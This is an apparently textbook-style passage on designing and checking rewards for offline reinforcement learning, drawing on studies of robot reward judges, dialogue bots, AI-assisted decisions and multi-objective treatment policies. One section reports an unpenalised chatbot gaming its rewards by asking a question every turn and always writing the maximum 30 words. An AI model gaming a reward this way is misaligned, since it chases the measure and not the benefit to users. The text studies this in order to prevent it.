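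Collecting more comparisons does not make up for having too little logged data. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives an error bound for this kind of learning with two terms, one that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of logged steps. Both terms are larger when the log covers the best policy poorly. The paper's method, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from the log and has people compare simulated episodes, so they can judge behaviour that might be optimal even if no logged episode shows it in full.

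### Contrasting good examples with everything else

Sometimes the analyst has a few episodes known to be good and thousands of unknown quality. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell the two groups apart and used its output as the reward. Their method, ORIL, needs no scores or comparisons. The reward is near 1 for frames that look like the demonstrations and near 0 for frames that look like the rest.

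The typical error is that the network learns to give low scores to successes among the unlabelled episodes. In the robot-arm datasets, about a quarter of the 8,000 episodes for each task succeeded, and the researchers used only about one in sixteen of those as demonstrations. ORIL corrects for this with positive-unlabelled learning, which uses the demonstrations as a sample of successes to estimate how much the unlabelled successes add to the training error, then subtracts that amount. This requires an estimate of how common the unlabelled successes are.

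The network can also separate the groups by something irrelevant, such as the lighting on the day of the demonstrations. A variant of ORIL therefore requires that the network cannot tell the groups apart from the first ten observations of an episode, before the robot has done anything meaningful. A third precaution is to train the reward network on only half of the unlabelled data, so that it cannot memorise which episodes were demonstrations.

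On a task of sliding an object, the policy trained with ORIL's rewards scored 214, compared with 181 for imitating the demonstrations and 312 for training on the true reward. Giving every demonstration frame a 1 and every other frame a 0, without a reward network, scored 58. Bad data also affected ORIL less than imitation. When the researchers doubled a walking dataset by adding episodes from poor policies, ORIL's score went from 829 to 836, while the score for imitating all the data fell from 396 to 248. But on a running task with a simulated humanoid, the same change lowered ORIL's score by 27%.

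### Models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can score a recorded episode from its video and a description of the task. This costs far less than human labelling. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes. Each model scored how far the robot got on a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Measured against scores that people had checked, the average error was 0.69 points for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Answering 3 every time would give an average error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. These commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

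The averages don't show how much error varies between settings. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of episodes and 1.37 on another. A judge with a good published score may therefore be inaccurate on a particular log.

Lee and colleagues also trained their own judge, RoboReward 8B, which had the lowest average error at 0.67. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so they made some from videos of successes. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. When they left out these artificial failures, the error of a smaller version of their model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

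They then used different judges to train a real robot arm by trial, starting from the same policy each time. The success rates come from 20 trials per task:

| Source of rewards | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an average error of 0.91 in the earlier test, so a difference of about a quarter of a point in two judges' average error coincided with a large difference in results. In simulation, the researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it. They also found that learned progress scores worked much better than learned labels of success or failure.

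Progress is easy to define in a successful episode, where a judge can learn to score the halfway frame 0.5. In a failed episode, progress can rise and fall, and labelling it takes a lot of work. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a judge on both progress scores and comparisons between whole episodes, because it is easy to tell that a success is better than a failure. They built some comparisons by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. They also gave the judge the same number of frames from every video, so that it couldn't use length as a sign of quality. Their judge separated successful episodes from poor ones better than earlier judges did, a relative improvement of 32%.

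Judges that compare images have similar error rates. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent, labelling more than 70% of pairs correctly on every task. A smaller open model, Phi-3.5-Vision, reached 90% on two tasks but was unreliable across the full set.

If the log records the true outcome for some episodes, an analyst can test a judge before training anything. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes such a check on about 10,000 recorded robot runs in each of four groups of tasks. Two judges did poorly on the same group, and training later helped least on that group. The paper emphasizes precision, the share of episodes labelled as successes that really were, because a false success trains the policy to repeat a failure.

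### Reading the user's next reply

In a log of conversations, the judge can be a language model that reads the whole exchange or only the user's next message. A reply like "that worked, thanks" suggests success, and a rephrased version of the same question suggests failure. Such labels cost little and need no survey, but what a reply means depends on what the assistant has just done. After a clarifying question, the user's next message usually answers it without indicating whether the assistant helped. After a direct answer, many users leave without replying, which could mean that the answer worked or that they gave up.

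Suppose a model labels the 1,000 help conversations and correctly recognises 90% of the solved ones. The effect of its mistakes on the unsolved ones depends on whether they are spread evenly:

| | Answer at once: labelled solved | Ask first: labelled solved |
|---|---|---|
| No labelling errors | 60% | 70% |
| Model calls 20% of unsolved conversations solved | 62% | 69% |
| Same, but 40% where the assistant answered at once | 70% | 69% |

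If the model errs equally often on both actions, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7 but the order stays the same. If it mistakes silence for success, it errs more often on direct answers, and the worse action comes out ahead. It still labels about 80% of conversations correctly, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The analyst can measure the labeller's error rates by having people label a random sample of conversations for each action. The recognition rate is the share of real successes that the labeller marks as successes, and the false-success rate is the share of failures that it marks as successes. The true success rate is then (labelled rate − false-success rate) / (recognition rate − false-success rate). For direct answers, this gives (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60, which matches the true rate.

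### Timing, and whose behaviour to reward

Because a log is complete, a label for one step can use events that happened later. For example, the reward for the assistant's first message could depend on whether the user came back the next day. The state must not include these later events, because they won't have happened yet when the policy has to act.

Rewards based on later events can also easily count the same outcome more than once. If the analyst gives every message in a solved conversation a reward of 1, a problem solved in eight messages gets a total of 8 and one solved in two gets 2. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to prolong conversations. Placing the 1 only on the last step avoids this. The outcome also depends partly on what the logging policy did after a given step, and a new policy may act differently. Copying the final outcome onto an early step therefore credits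 that step for the logging policy's later choices.

Delayed outcomes can be missing for conversations near the end of a log. If the reward is "no repeat question within seven days", the log ends before the seven days are up for conversations from its last week. The analyst should leave these conversations out, because counting them as successes would favour whatever the assistant did most in that week.

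A single label at the end of an episode also carries less information than a label at every step. Ren and Xie's *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that if the label measures the sum of the hidden step rewards, the number of episodes needed grows by an additional factor of H, the number of steps. For 20-step episodes, that is about 20 times as many, ignoring constants. The same rate holds if people compare whole episodes instead of scoring them.

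Learning takes far more episodes if an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds. If each of 20 steps has two options, one of them right, and the logged choices were made at random, only about one episode in a million succeeds, and the failures don't show which step went wrong. Ren and Xie prove that in the worst case the number of episodes needed grows as 2^H for episodes of H steps, even if the log contains every action at every step. Any log field that records whether an intermediate step succeeded is very valuable for such a task.

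The analyst also has to decide whether to reward what the agent did or how people responded. A penalty for asking a question depends only on the agent's action, so the analyst knows it for both actions in all 1,000 help conversations. Whether the user's problem went away is known only for the action the assistant took. Rewards for the agent's actions are therefore easier to estimate, but they build in the designer's opinion about how to do the job. Rewards for people's responses are closer to what people want but noisier, and an agent may find ways to produce the response without the benefit. Many rewards combine the two. With a penalty of 0.05 per clarifying question, asking first still scores higher than answering at once, 0.65 to 0.60. With a penalty of 0.15, answering at once scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55.

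### When two rewards are the same

Two rewards can give different numbers at every step and still lead to the same best policy. The main case is potential-based shaping. The analyst assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and replaces the reward r with:

r′ = r + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains points for reaching a promising state and loses them on leaving it. For example, suppose the help assistant can either answer directly or ask a clarifying question and answer in a second step, with a discount γ of 0.9. Suppose also that a direct answer solves the problem 60% of the time and an answer after clarification 70% of the time. The potentials are 0.2 at the start, 0.5 once the user has clarified the question and 0 at the end.

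| Step | Average original reward | Average shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.40 |
| Ask first | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Answer after clarification | 0.70 | 0.70 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.20 |

Under the original reward, answering at once has a value of 0.60, and asking first has a value of 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. Under the shaped reward, the values are 0.40 and 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.43. Shaping lowers both values by 0.2, so asking first is still better by 0.03.

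This works for any potential. Over a whole episode, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, which no policy can change. The potential has to be zero where episodes end. If a log cuts episodes off at a time limit and the last state has a potential above zero, the leftover amount can change which policy is best. An ordinary bonus for asking, which is never subtracted later, is not shaping of this kind and can also change the best policy.

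An analyst can check for duplicate rewards before training a policy for each candidate. For every logged episode, the analyst computes the discounted total under both rewards and takes the difference. If the difference depends only on the starting state, the two rewards rank all policies that stay within the logged behaviour in the same order. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, so the analyst should put both rewards on the same scale before comparing them. The check doesn't work on clips that start or end mid-episode, because the potentials at their ends don't cancel. For the same reason, two people who want the same policy can disagree about which of two short clips is better.

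Shaping also offers a safer way to use an unreliable judge. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) used small models to compare images of robot tasks, and added a potential based on their answers to a plain reward for success. On the drawer-opening and door-opening tasks, the labels were close to random. Agents learning by trial and error still did slightly better with this shaping than with the success reward alone. With such labels, a method that used the judge's output directly as the reward did worse than the success reward. With a fixed log, bad potentials could still distort the results of an algorithm that must estimate the values of rarely logged actions, because the shaping terms cancel exactly only when the value estimates are exact.

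## Training a separate policy for each reward

The most direct way to use several candidate rewards is to train a separate policy for each. The analyst computes one reward for every step in the log, trains a policy offline on the relabelled data, then repeats the process on the same log with the next reward. Every run should use the same algorithm and settings, with the rewards on a common scale, because otherwise the policies may differ for reasons unrelated to the rewards.

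For the help assistant, which makes one decision per conversation, training only requires comparing average rewards. Longer sequences of decisions need a learning algorithm, and ordinary Q-learning tends to fail on logged data regardless of the reward.

### How the maximum goes wrong

Suppose a state offers three actions. Two of them have a true value of 10 and appear hundreds of times in the log, so their estimates are close to 10. The third has a true value of 2 but never appears, and a neural network, extrapolating from other states, puts it at 14. Q-learning then goes wrong in steps:

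1. The Bellman equation uses the highest estimate as the value of the state, so the state's value becomes 14.
2. With a discount of 0.9, every action that leads to this state gets credit for 12.6 when it should get 9.
3. Earlier states pick up the error in the same way, so the policy steers towards this state from far off.
4. On arrival, the policy takes the third action and gets 2.

Training on a log never reaches the fourth step, so further training only spreads the error.

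This happens even if the estimates are right on average. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. With 20,000 actions, the excess is about 4. The chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained had that many actions, because they chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The excess also builds up from step to step. If taking the maximum adds b at every step, the Q-values end up too high by bγ/(1 − γ), which is 9b when γ is 0.9.

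### Pessimism

Pessimism means assigning low values to actions that the log barely covers. The simplest version subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of logged examples n grows, such as 5/√n. An action with an estimate of 10 and 100 examples counts as 9.5, while one with an estimate of 13 and a single example counts as 8, so the policy picks the first. Other versions exclude rare actions, or penalise the policy for departing from the logged behaviour. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes all of these as ways to maximise a lower bound on performance instead of a best guess.

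Counting doesn't work for free text because almost every state is new. Jaques and colleagues instead ran their value network five times on the same input, each time switching off a random set of its units, and used the lowest of the five estimates. The estimates tend to vary more where there is less data, so the lowest one is further below the average there.

### A penalty for leaving a prior policy

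Their main safeguard was a penalty for moving away from a prior policy p(a | s), a language model that they had already trained on ordinary dialogue. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The new policy should maximise:

L(q) = E_q[ r(τ) ] / c − KL(q ‖ p)

Here τ is a sequence of actions, r(τ) is its total reward, and q(τ) and p(τ) are its probabilities under the new policy π and under the prior. The constant c weights the penalty relative to the reward, so a larger c keeps the policy closer to the prior.

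By definition, KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over sequences from the new policy. Each of those probabilities is a product of one probability per step, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. Substituting the sums gives:

L(q) = E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ)/c + log p(aₜ | sₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

The penalised problem is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with two extra terms in the reward for each step. The term log p penalises the policy for choosing words that are unlikely under the prior. A word with a prior probability of 1 in 10 reduces the reward by 2.3 points, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 reduces it by 9.2. The term −log π rewards the policy for spreading probability over several words, which matters because dialogue models easily start repeating a few stock phrases.

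With a single decision, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp( r(a)/c )

For the help assistant, the prior is the logging policy, which answers with probability 0.8 and asks with probability 0.2. The reward is "solved", with a value of 0.60 for answering and 0.70 for asking. The table shows how often the new policy asks first. The last column adds a hypothetical third action with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and a greatly overestimated value of 1.0.

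| c | Asks first | Takes the overrated third action, if it is available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | 97% | over 99.9% |

With c at 0.02, the policy makes nearly full use of the true difference between asking and answering, but it has almost no protection from the error. The penalty protects against such errors only if c is large compared with their likely size. If an action has a prior probability of exactly zero, an error in its value does no harm whatever the value of c, because the policy can never choose that action.

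For sequences, Jaques and colleagues also tried a version of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with a sum over all possible next actions:

Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + log p(a | s) + γ · log Σₐ′ exp( Ψ(s′, a′) )

The policy then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Ψ). Because Ψ includes log p, an overestimated reward for an improbable word adds little to the sum.

### One log of conversations, eight rewards

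Jaques and colleagues tested this on real users. They trained over 40 dialogue models with different designs, on film dialogue and on posts from the website Reddit, and put them online for people to chat with. After several months they had a log of 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They then wrote rewards for it:

- the sentiment of the user's reply, scored by a model that had learned to predict the emojis in tweets;
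- whether sentiment improved over the conversation;
- laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha" in the user's reply;
- the number of words in the user's reply;
- the length of the conversation;
- the similarity in meaning between the user's message and the bot's reply;
- questions, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark.

Users could also vote individual replies up or down, which gave an eighth reward.

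To compare training methods, the researchers combined the first seven rewards with roughly equal weights and trained a bot with each method. They put the bots online and recruited 90 people, who gave 718 ratings, each after at least three turns with a bot. Raters scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35.

The three bots with the KL penalty averaged 13.98, 14.67 and 14.44. The paper reports 11.91 for ordinary Q-learning, although the five component scores add up to 10.92. Taking the lowest of five estimates in ordinary Q-learning gave 11.07, so that form of pessimism did little without the penalty. A fourth approach, which drew candidate words from the prior and chose the one with the highest Q-value, scored 10.58. It scored poorly because the Q-values had become unrealistic, and its replies were varied but incoherent.

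The bot without a penalty earned reward in the easiest ways, by asking a question every turn and always using the maximum of 30 words. It produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The penalised bots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful, probably because users in the log had responded well to such replies.

The researchers then trained one bot for each reward, all with the KL penalty:

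| Reward | Total rating (5 to 35) |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 |
| Questions | 14.71 ± 1.63 |
| Words elicited | 13.70 ± 1.44 |
| Improving sentiment | 13.60 ± 1.63 |
| Conversation length | 13.57 ± 1.84 |
| Votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 |
| Laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.43 ± 1.75 |

The differences are small compared with the margins. The sentiment bot scored 2.4 points higher than the votes bot, and the margin on that difference is about 2.2 if the margins are treated as 95% intervals. This is weak evidence because eight bots allow 28 pairwise comparisons. All the bots also did poorly in absolute terms, with the best averaging about 3 out of 7 per question.

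The questions bot came second and had the highest fluency score, 4.31. The reward for questions had contributed to the unpenalised bot's failure, so whether a reward is usable depends partly on how strongly the training method constrains the policy to sensible behaviour. The result for votes doesn't show that votes are a bad measure of quality, because it probably reflects how rarely people voted, even though the instructions asked them to.

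Training a bot on a reward didn't always increase that reward. The bots trained on questions and sentiment raised their own rewards with new users, but the bot trained on words elicited wasn't the best at getting users to write more, and the laughter bot mainly became supportive and cheerful. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the log was too small to show what makes people write long replies. Another possible cause is that the prior was a single language model, while more than 40 models had produced the log, so a reply could be likely under the prior and still have no close match in the data.

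According to a footnote, the trained bots drew more positive reactions from users than the prior model did, as measured by the rewards, but raters did not judge them better. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement in ratings to the rewards, which they say don't fully capture what makes a conversation good. The large gap between the bots trained with and without a penalty therefore comes mostly from the damage that training without a penalty did to a working model.

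### Helping people decide, or helping them learn

The penalty matters less when the log is small in scope and covers every action. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used Q-learning on such a log to learn a policy for what kind of help an AI adviser should give. It used no pessimism and stored values in a table instead of a neural network. People chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, and for each question the adviser could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a recommendation on request, or nothing.

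The log came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions, with the type of help for each question picked almost evenly at random. The state recorded the topic, whether the AI was right, two measures of the person's knowledge, and their "need for cognition" (how much they enjoy thinking hard). This gives 64 states and 256 state-action pairs, so the 3,408 logged decisions average about 13 per pair.

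Buçinca and colleagues computed two rewards from the same answers. One was whether the person got the current question right. The other was whether they later answered a test question on the same topic correctly without help, which the researchers credited back to the earlier help. They also combined the two:

r = (1 − λ) · accuracy now + λ · accuracy on the later test

A λ of 0 trains the policy for accuracy, a λ of 1 for learning, and a λ of 0.5 for both. The accuracy policy tended to give a recommendation when the AI was right and no help when the AI was wrong. For people low in need for cognition, the learning policy more often gave explanations without a recommendation, which leave people to reach the answer themselves.

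To test whether the difference between the two personality groups' policies was noise, the researchers shuffled the group labels 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. Under the learning reward, the real groups' policies differed more than those of almost all the shuffled groups (p = 0.002). Under the accuracy reward, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.10).

Two experiments then tested the policies on new people, 316 in the first and 964 in the second. Training for accuracy worked in both. In the first, people high in need for cognition got 75% of questions right with the accuracy policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, the accuracy policy beat three comparison policies: one that always gave a recommendation with an explanation, one that always gave only an explanation, and one that chose at random. The policy trained for both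 goals did about as well on each as the policy trained for that goal alone.

Policies trained to improve learning mostly failed to do so. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition did better on the later test with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but no better than people who always got a recommendation with an explanation. In the second, larger experiment, no policy significantly changed test scores in either need-for-cognition group. This experiment gave people fewer practice questions, which may have left them less to learn. The reward was also weaker, because it used a single test answer to measure the effect of several earlier pieces of help.

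The accuracy result relied on a state that included whether the AI's recommendation was correct, which a real system could only estimate. Much of the gain came from withholding wrong recommendations, so a system with a rough measure of its own uncertainty would probably gain less.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Shin and colleagues found that policies trained on a constant reward can do well. Li and colleagues also tested misleading rewards and worked out when this happens. In standard logs of simulated robots, they replaced the true reward with zero, random numbers, or its negative, which gives the best behaviour the lowest reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. The table gives results for ATAC, one of the most pessimistic of these algorithms, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Both robots in the table are supposed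 to move forward as fast as possible.

| Log | Logged behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, one mediocre policy | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 |
| Cheetah, mediocre and expert mixed | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

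Policies trained on the first log hopped forward about equally well whether they were rewarded or penalized for moving forward. Both were far better than the behaviour in the log, so the algorithm wasn't just copying it.

This happens because a hopper's episode ends when it falls, and pessimism gives a low value to anything beyond the data, including what happens after a fall. Even with a reward of zero everywhere, training therefore favors policies that avoid falling, a tendency Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. In this log, the hoppers that stayed up longest also travelled furthest, so a policy that avoids falling ends up moving forward. Imitation gains less because it copies one action at a time, regardless of whether the sequence ends in a fall.

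The effect has two conditions. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough to plan many steps ahead to stay within the data. CQL, a widely used offline method, scored 81.4 with the true reward on a log from a two-legged walker and 2.0 with zero reward. The log must also have what the paper calls a positive bias, meaning that policies that stay within the data and do well under the wrong reward also do well under the true one. The cheetah never falls and all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data does not favor faster policies, and policies trained with wrong rewards did about as well as imitation or worse. The second hopper log came from many policies and contained several ways to stay upright, so the algorithm needed the reward to choose between them.

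The size of the effect in the table depends on two choices in the experiment. For each reward, the researchers picked the strength of pessimism that gave the best true score, which nobody can do with only a log. When they used a wrong reward, they also deleted the steps in which the robot fell. If those steps had stayed in the data, pessimism would not have kept the policy from falling. Deleting them under the true reward made little difference, raising ATAC's score on the first log from 84.8 to 88.1.

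Deleting bad steps from the log can replace part of a reward. On 16 simulated tasks with safety limits, the researchers removed every unsafe step and trained ATAC as usual. ATAC stayed within the limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised safety method on each task. On the four tasks that involved driving in a circle, it exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six.

A strong positive bias in the log is mostly a disadvantage for someone with several candidate rewards, because relabelling the log with each reward and retraining may produce nearly the same policy every time. If the log is biased towards something nobody wants, such as treating one group of people worse, Li and colleagues warn that a new reward will not easily correct it. More varied data makes the policy respond to the reward, which helps when the reward is right but also means that a wrong reward can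 make the policy worse.

### Checking against a zero reward

These results are a reason to run a zero-reward control in every project of this kind. One zero-reward policy is enough for all the candidate rewards. The analyst trains it with the same algorithm and settings as the other policies and scores it under each candidate reward, either by running it or by off-policy evaluation. If the policy trained on a candidate reward scores barely higher than the zero-reward policy under that reward, the reward contributed almost nothing.

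The control should use a reward of zero, because any other constant would favour longer or shorter episodes. It also needs several training runs, because results vary a lot between random starting points. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the two runs they used to choose the strength of pessimism averaged 101.1, while ten new runs with the same settings averaged 58.8.

They also propose a score for the bias in a log, based on the true performance of policies trained with zero, random and negated rewards:

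bias = J* / (J* − worst of the three)

J* is an estimate of the best possible performance, and the score is infinite if the worst of the three reaches J*. With J* at 100, the first hopper log scores about 12 and the first cheetah log about 1.7. Calculating the score requires the true reward, so it is more useful for choosing test data than for a project where the reward is uncertain.

Under the KL penalty, a zero-reward control needs no training, because the penalty is then the whole objective and the prior minimises it. The footnote in the chatbot study therefore reports a zero-reward control. The policies trained on the rewards beat this control on users' reactions but not on raters' judgements.

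### Using data gathered for other tasks

A log often combines a small part labelled for the current goal with a much larger part gathered for other purposes. If no formula can label the rest, the analyst can train a reward model to do it. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested the much cruder method of giving every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, normally zero.

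In the help log, suppose staff check whether the problem was solved in a random 10% of conversations, and the analyst labels the rest 0. The average reward falls from 0.60 to 0.06 for answering and from 0.70 to 0.07 for asking, so asking still has the higher average. If staff instead check 20% of the direct answers and 10% of the clarifying questions, the averages become 0.12 and 0.07, and the order reverses. Filling in 0 avoids this error when every action has the same share of labels. The filled-in value also has to be the lowest possible reward. If the reward subtracts points for each message, a 0 would make unlabelled conversations look better than many labelled ones.

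Yu and colleagues varied the quality of both parts for the hopper, with 10,000 labelled steps and a million unlabelled ones:

| Labelled part | Unlabelled part | Labelled part only | Everything, zero labels | Everything, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Mediocre | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
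| Random | Mediocre | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |

When the unlabelled data came from experts, wrong labels worked nearly as well as true ones, because a pessimistic algorithm stays close to the behaviour in the data and most of that behaviour was excellent. When the labelled data was mediocre and the unlabelled data was random, the false zeros hurt performance considerably. In the second row, true rewards gave the same low score as zeros, so the harm came from adding a million mediocre steps to 10,000 expert ones, not from the labels.

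Conservative data sharing addresses this by taking a step from another task only if the step's Q-value for the current task, estimated pessimistically, is above a cutoff set by the current task's own data. Members of the same team developed the method in 2021 for data with known rewards. The first column of results below uses only each task's own labelled data.

| Tasks | Own data only | All data, true rewards | Selected data, true rewards | All data, zero labels | Selected data, zero labels |
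|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing doors and drawers | 33.4% | 59.4% | 70.1% | 56.4% | 71.2% |
| Lifting and placing objects, from camera images | 60.8% | 66.4% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| Reaching seven goals in a large maze | 13.3% | 16.7% | 22.8% | 14.2% | 18.4% |

Selection helped even when every reward was correct. Relabelling the whole log and training on all of it is therefore a reasonable starting point, but training on a selection is also worth trying. In the first two rows, selected data with zero labels did as well as selected data with true rewards, even though the zeros were inaccurate, since about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task. On the hopper, in the case where zeros had done the most damage, selection raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2.

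A learned reward model did worse on average than labelling with a reward of zero. It averaged 41.0% on the door and drawer tasks, ranging from 99.3% for closing a door to 0% for opening one. Yu and colleagues attribute the worse average to steps where the model predicts too high a reward, because training steers the policy toward them. Zero labels avoid this because they can only be too low. The study's labelled sets were small, and a model trained on more or better labels could do better.

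Newer work also errs towards low rewards. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returns to learning a reward from the labelled data but, as Li and colleagues describe it, makes the learned reward pessimistic. Li and colleagues' own results give another reason why zero labels work, which is that the labels hardly matter if staying within the data is already good behaviour. The zero-reward control is therefore especially important here, because a good score after adding a million unlabelled steps may come from the behaviour in those steps rather than from the learned reward.

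## Computing the best policy for every weighting of the rewards

People who care about several rewards usually want a mixture of them, in proportions the analyst doesn't know. Lizotte and colleagues compute the best policy for every mixture of the listed rewards in one pass. Training one policy per reward would serve only people who care about a single reward, and training for a few chosen mixtures would miss the mixtures in between.

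With two rewards, the mixture is:

r(s, a, δ) = (1 − δ) · r₀(s, a) + δ · r₁(s, a)

The preference weight δ runs from 0, where only r₀ counts, to 1, where only r₁ counts.

### Four actions and one decision

The method starts with the last decision, where the value of an action is just its expected reward. Lizotte and colleagues illustrate this with four actions. Suppose they are treatments, r₀ scores symptom relief and r₁ scores how mild the side effects are:

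| Treatment | Relief | Mildness | Value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.5δ | δ is above 0.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1δ | never |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1δ | δ is between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6δ | δ is below 0.43 |

Each action's value is a straight line in δ. The lines for D and C cross where 0.8 − 0.6δ = 0.5 + 0.1δ, at δ = 3/7, or about 0.43. The lines for C and A cross at δ = 0.75. B's line is 0.2 below C's at every δ, so no weighting makes B the best choice. Lizotte and colleagues call such an action dominated.

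The best available value at each δ is the height of the highest line. It falls from 0.80 at δ = 0 to 0.54 at δ = 0.43, then rises to 0.575 at δ = 0.75 and 0.70 at δ = 1. The algorithm stores only these four values of δ, called knots, with the best value at each and the best treatment between them. To find the knots, it plots each treatment as a point, with relief on one axis and mildness on the other. The treatments that are best for some δ lie on the upper-right part of the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band stretched around the points would make. Finding the hull takes about as long as sorting the treatments.

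A doctor and patient can use this result without putting an exact number on their preferences. If they are sure that relief matters more than three times as much as mildness, δ is below 0.25 and D is the right choice. If δ is close to 0.43, D and C are about equally good, and the doctor and patient can choose based on cost or dosing schedule.

### Working backwards through time

Finding the best policy for earlier decisions requires solving the Bellman equation for every δ at once. Suppose a treatment leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state the best value has knots at 0.43 and 0.75, and in the other it has a knot at 0.6. The average of the two is also piecewise linear, with knots at 0.43, 0.6 and 0.75. Adding the immediate reward changes the slopes of the pieces but creates no new knots.

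The algorithm then compares the actions between each pair of neighbouring knots. Every action's value is a straight line there, so the hull method used for the last decision works here too. If one action is best at both ends of an interval, it is best throughout, so the algorithm skips that interval. It repeats these steps until it reaches the first decision.

Averaging over next states requires a table of transition probabilities, which isn't practical when the state includes continuous measurements such as symptom scores. Lizotte and colleagues replace the table with linear regression, which predicts an action's value from features of the state. At the last decision two regressions are enough, one for each reward, because the coefficients for any δ are a mixture of the two sets. At earlier decisions the regression has to predict, for each patient:

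y(δ) = (1 − δ) · r₀ + δ · r₁ + V(s′, δ)

V(s′, δ) is the best value from the patient's next state, and its knots differ between patients. The algorithm collects the knots of all patients, runs one regression at each and interpolates between them. The interpolation is exact because every patient's target is linear in δ between neighbouring knots.

Regression can make the estimated values non-convex in δ. The true best value is always convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as δ grows, because each policy's value is a straight line in δ and the highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards. Averaging over next states preserves convexity because probabilities are never negative. A regression prediction is also a weighted sum, but some of its weights can be negative. For example, if a straight line is fitted to three patients with severities of 0, 1 and 2, the prediction for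 severity 2 is 5/6 of that patient's target, plus 1/3 of the middle patient's, minus 1/6 of the mildest patient's. Subtracting a curve that bends upwards can produce one that bends downwards. Earlier exact algorithms assumed convexity and can't represent such a curve. A list of knots and values can, although the downward bends are themselves regression errors.

The number of knots limits how many decisions the method can handle. With N patients and A actions per decision, an action's value at the second-to-last decision can have up to N(A − 1) + 2 knots. For 1,000 patients and four treatments, that is 3,002, and one decision earlier the limit is about 9 million. The exact method therefore suits trials with two or three stages, not hospital stays with 20 steps. The policy is often much simpler than the value function, because the best action tends to be the same on neighbouring pieces. Lizotte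 and colleagues infer that a smooth approximation could work well with less computation.

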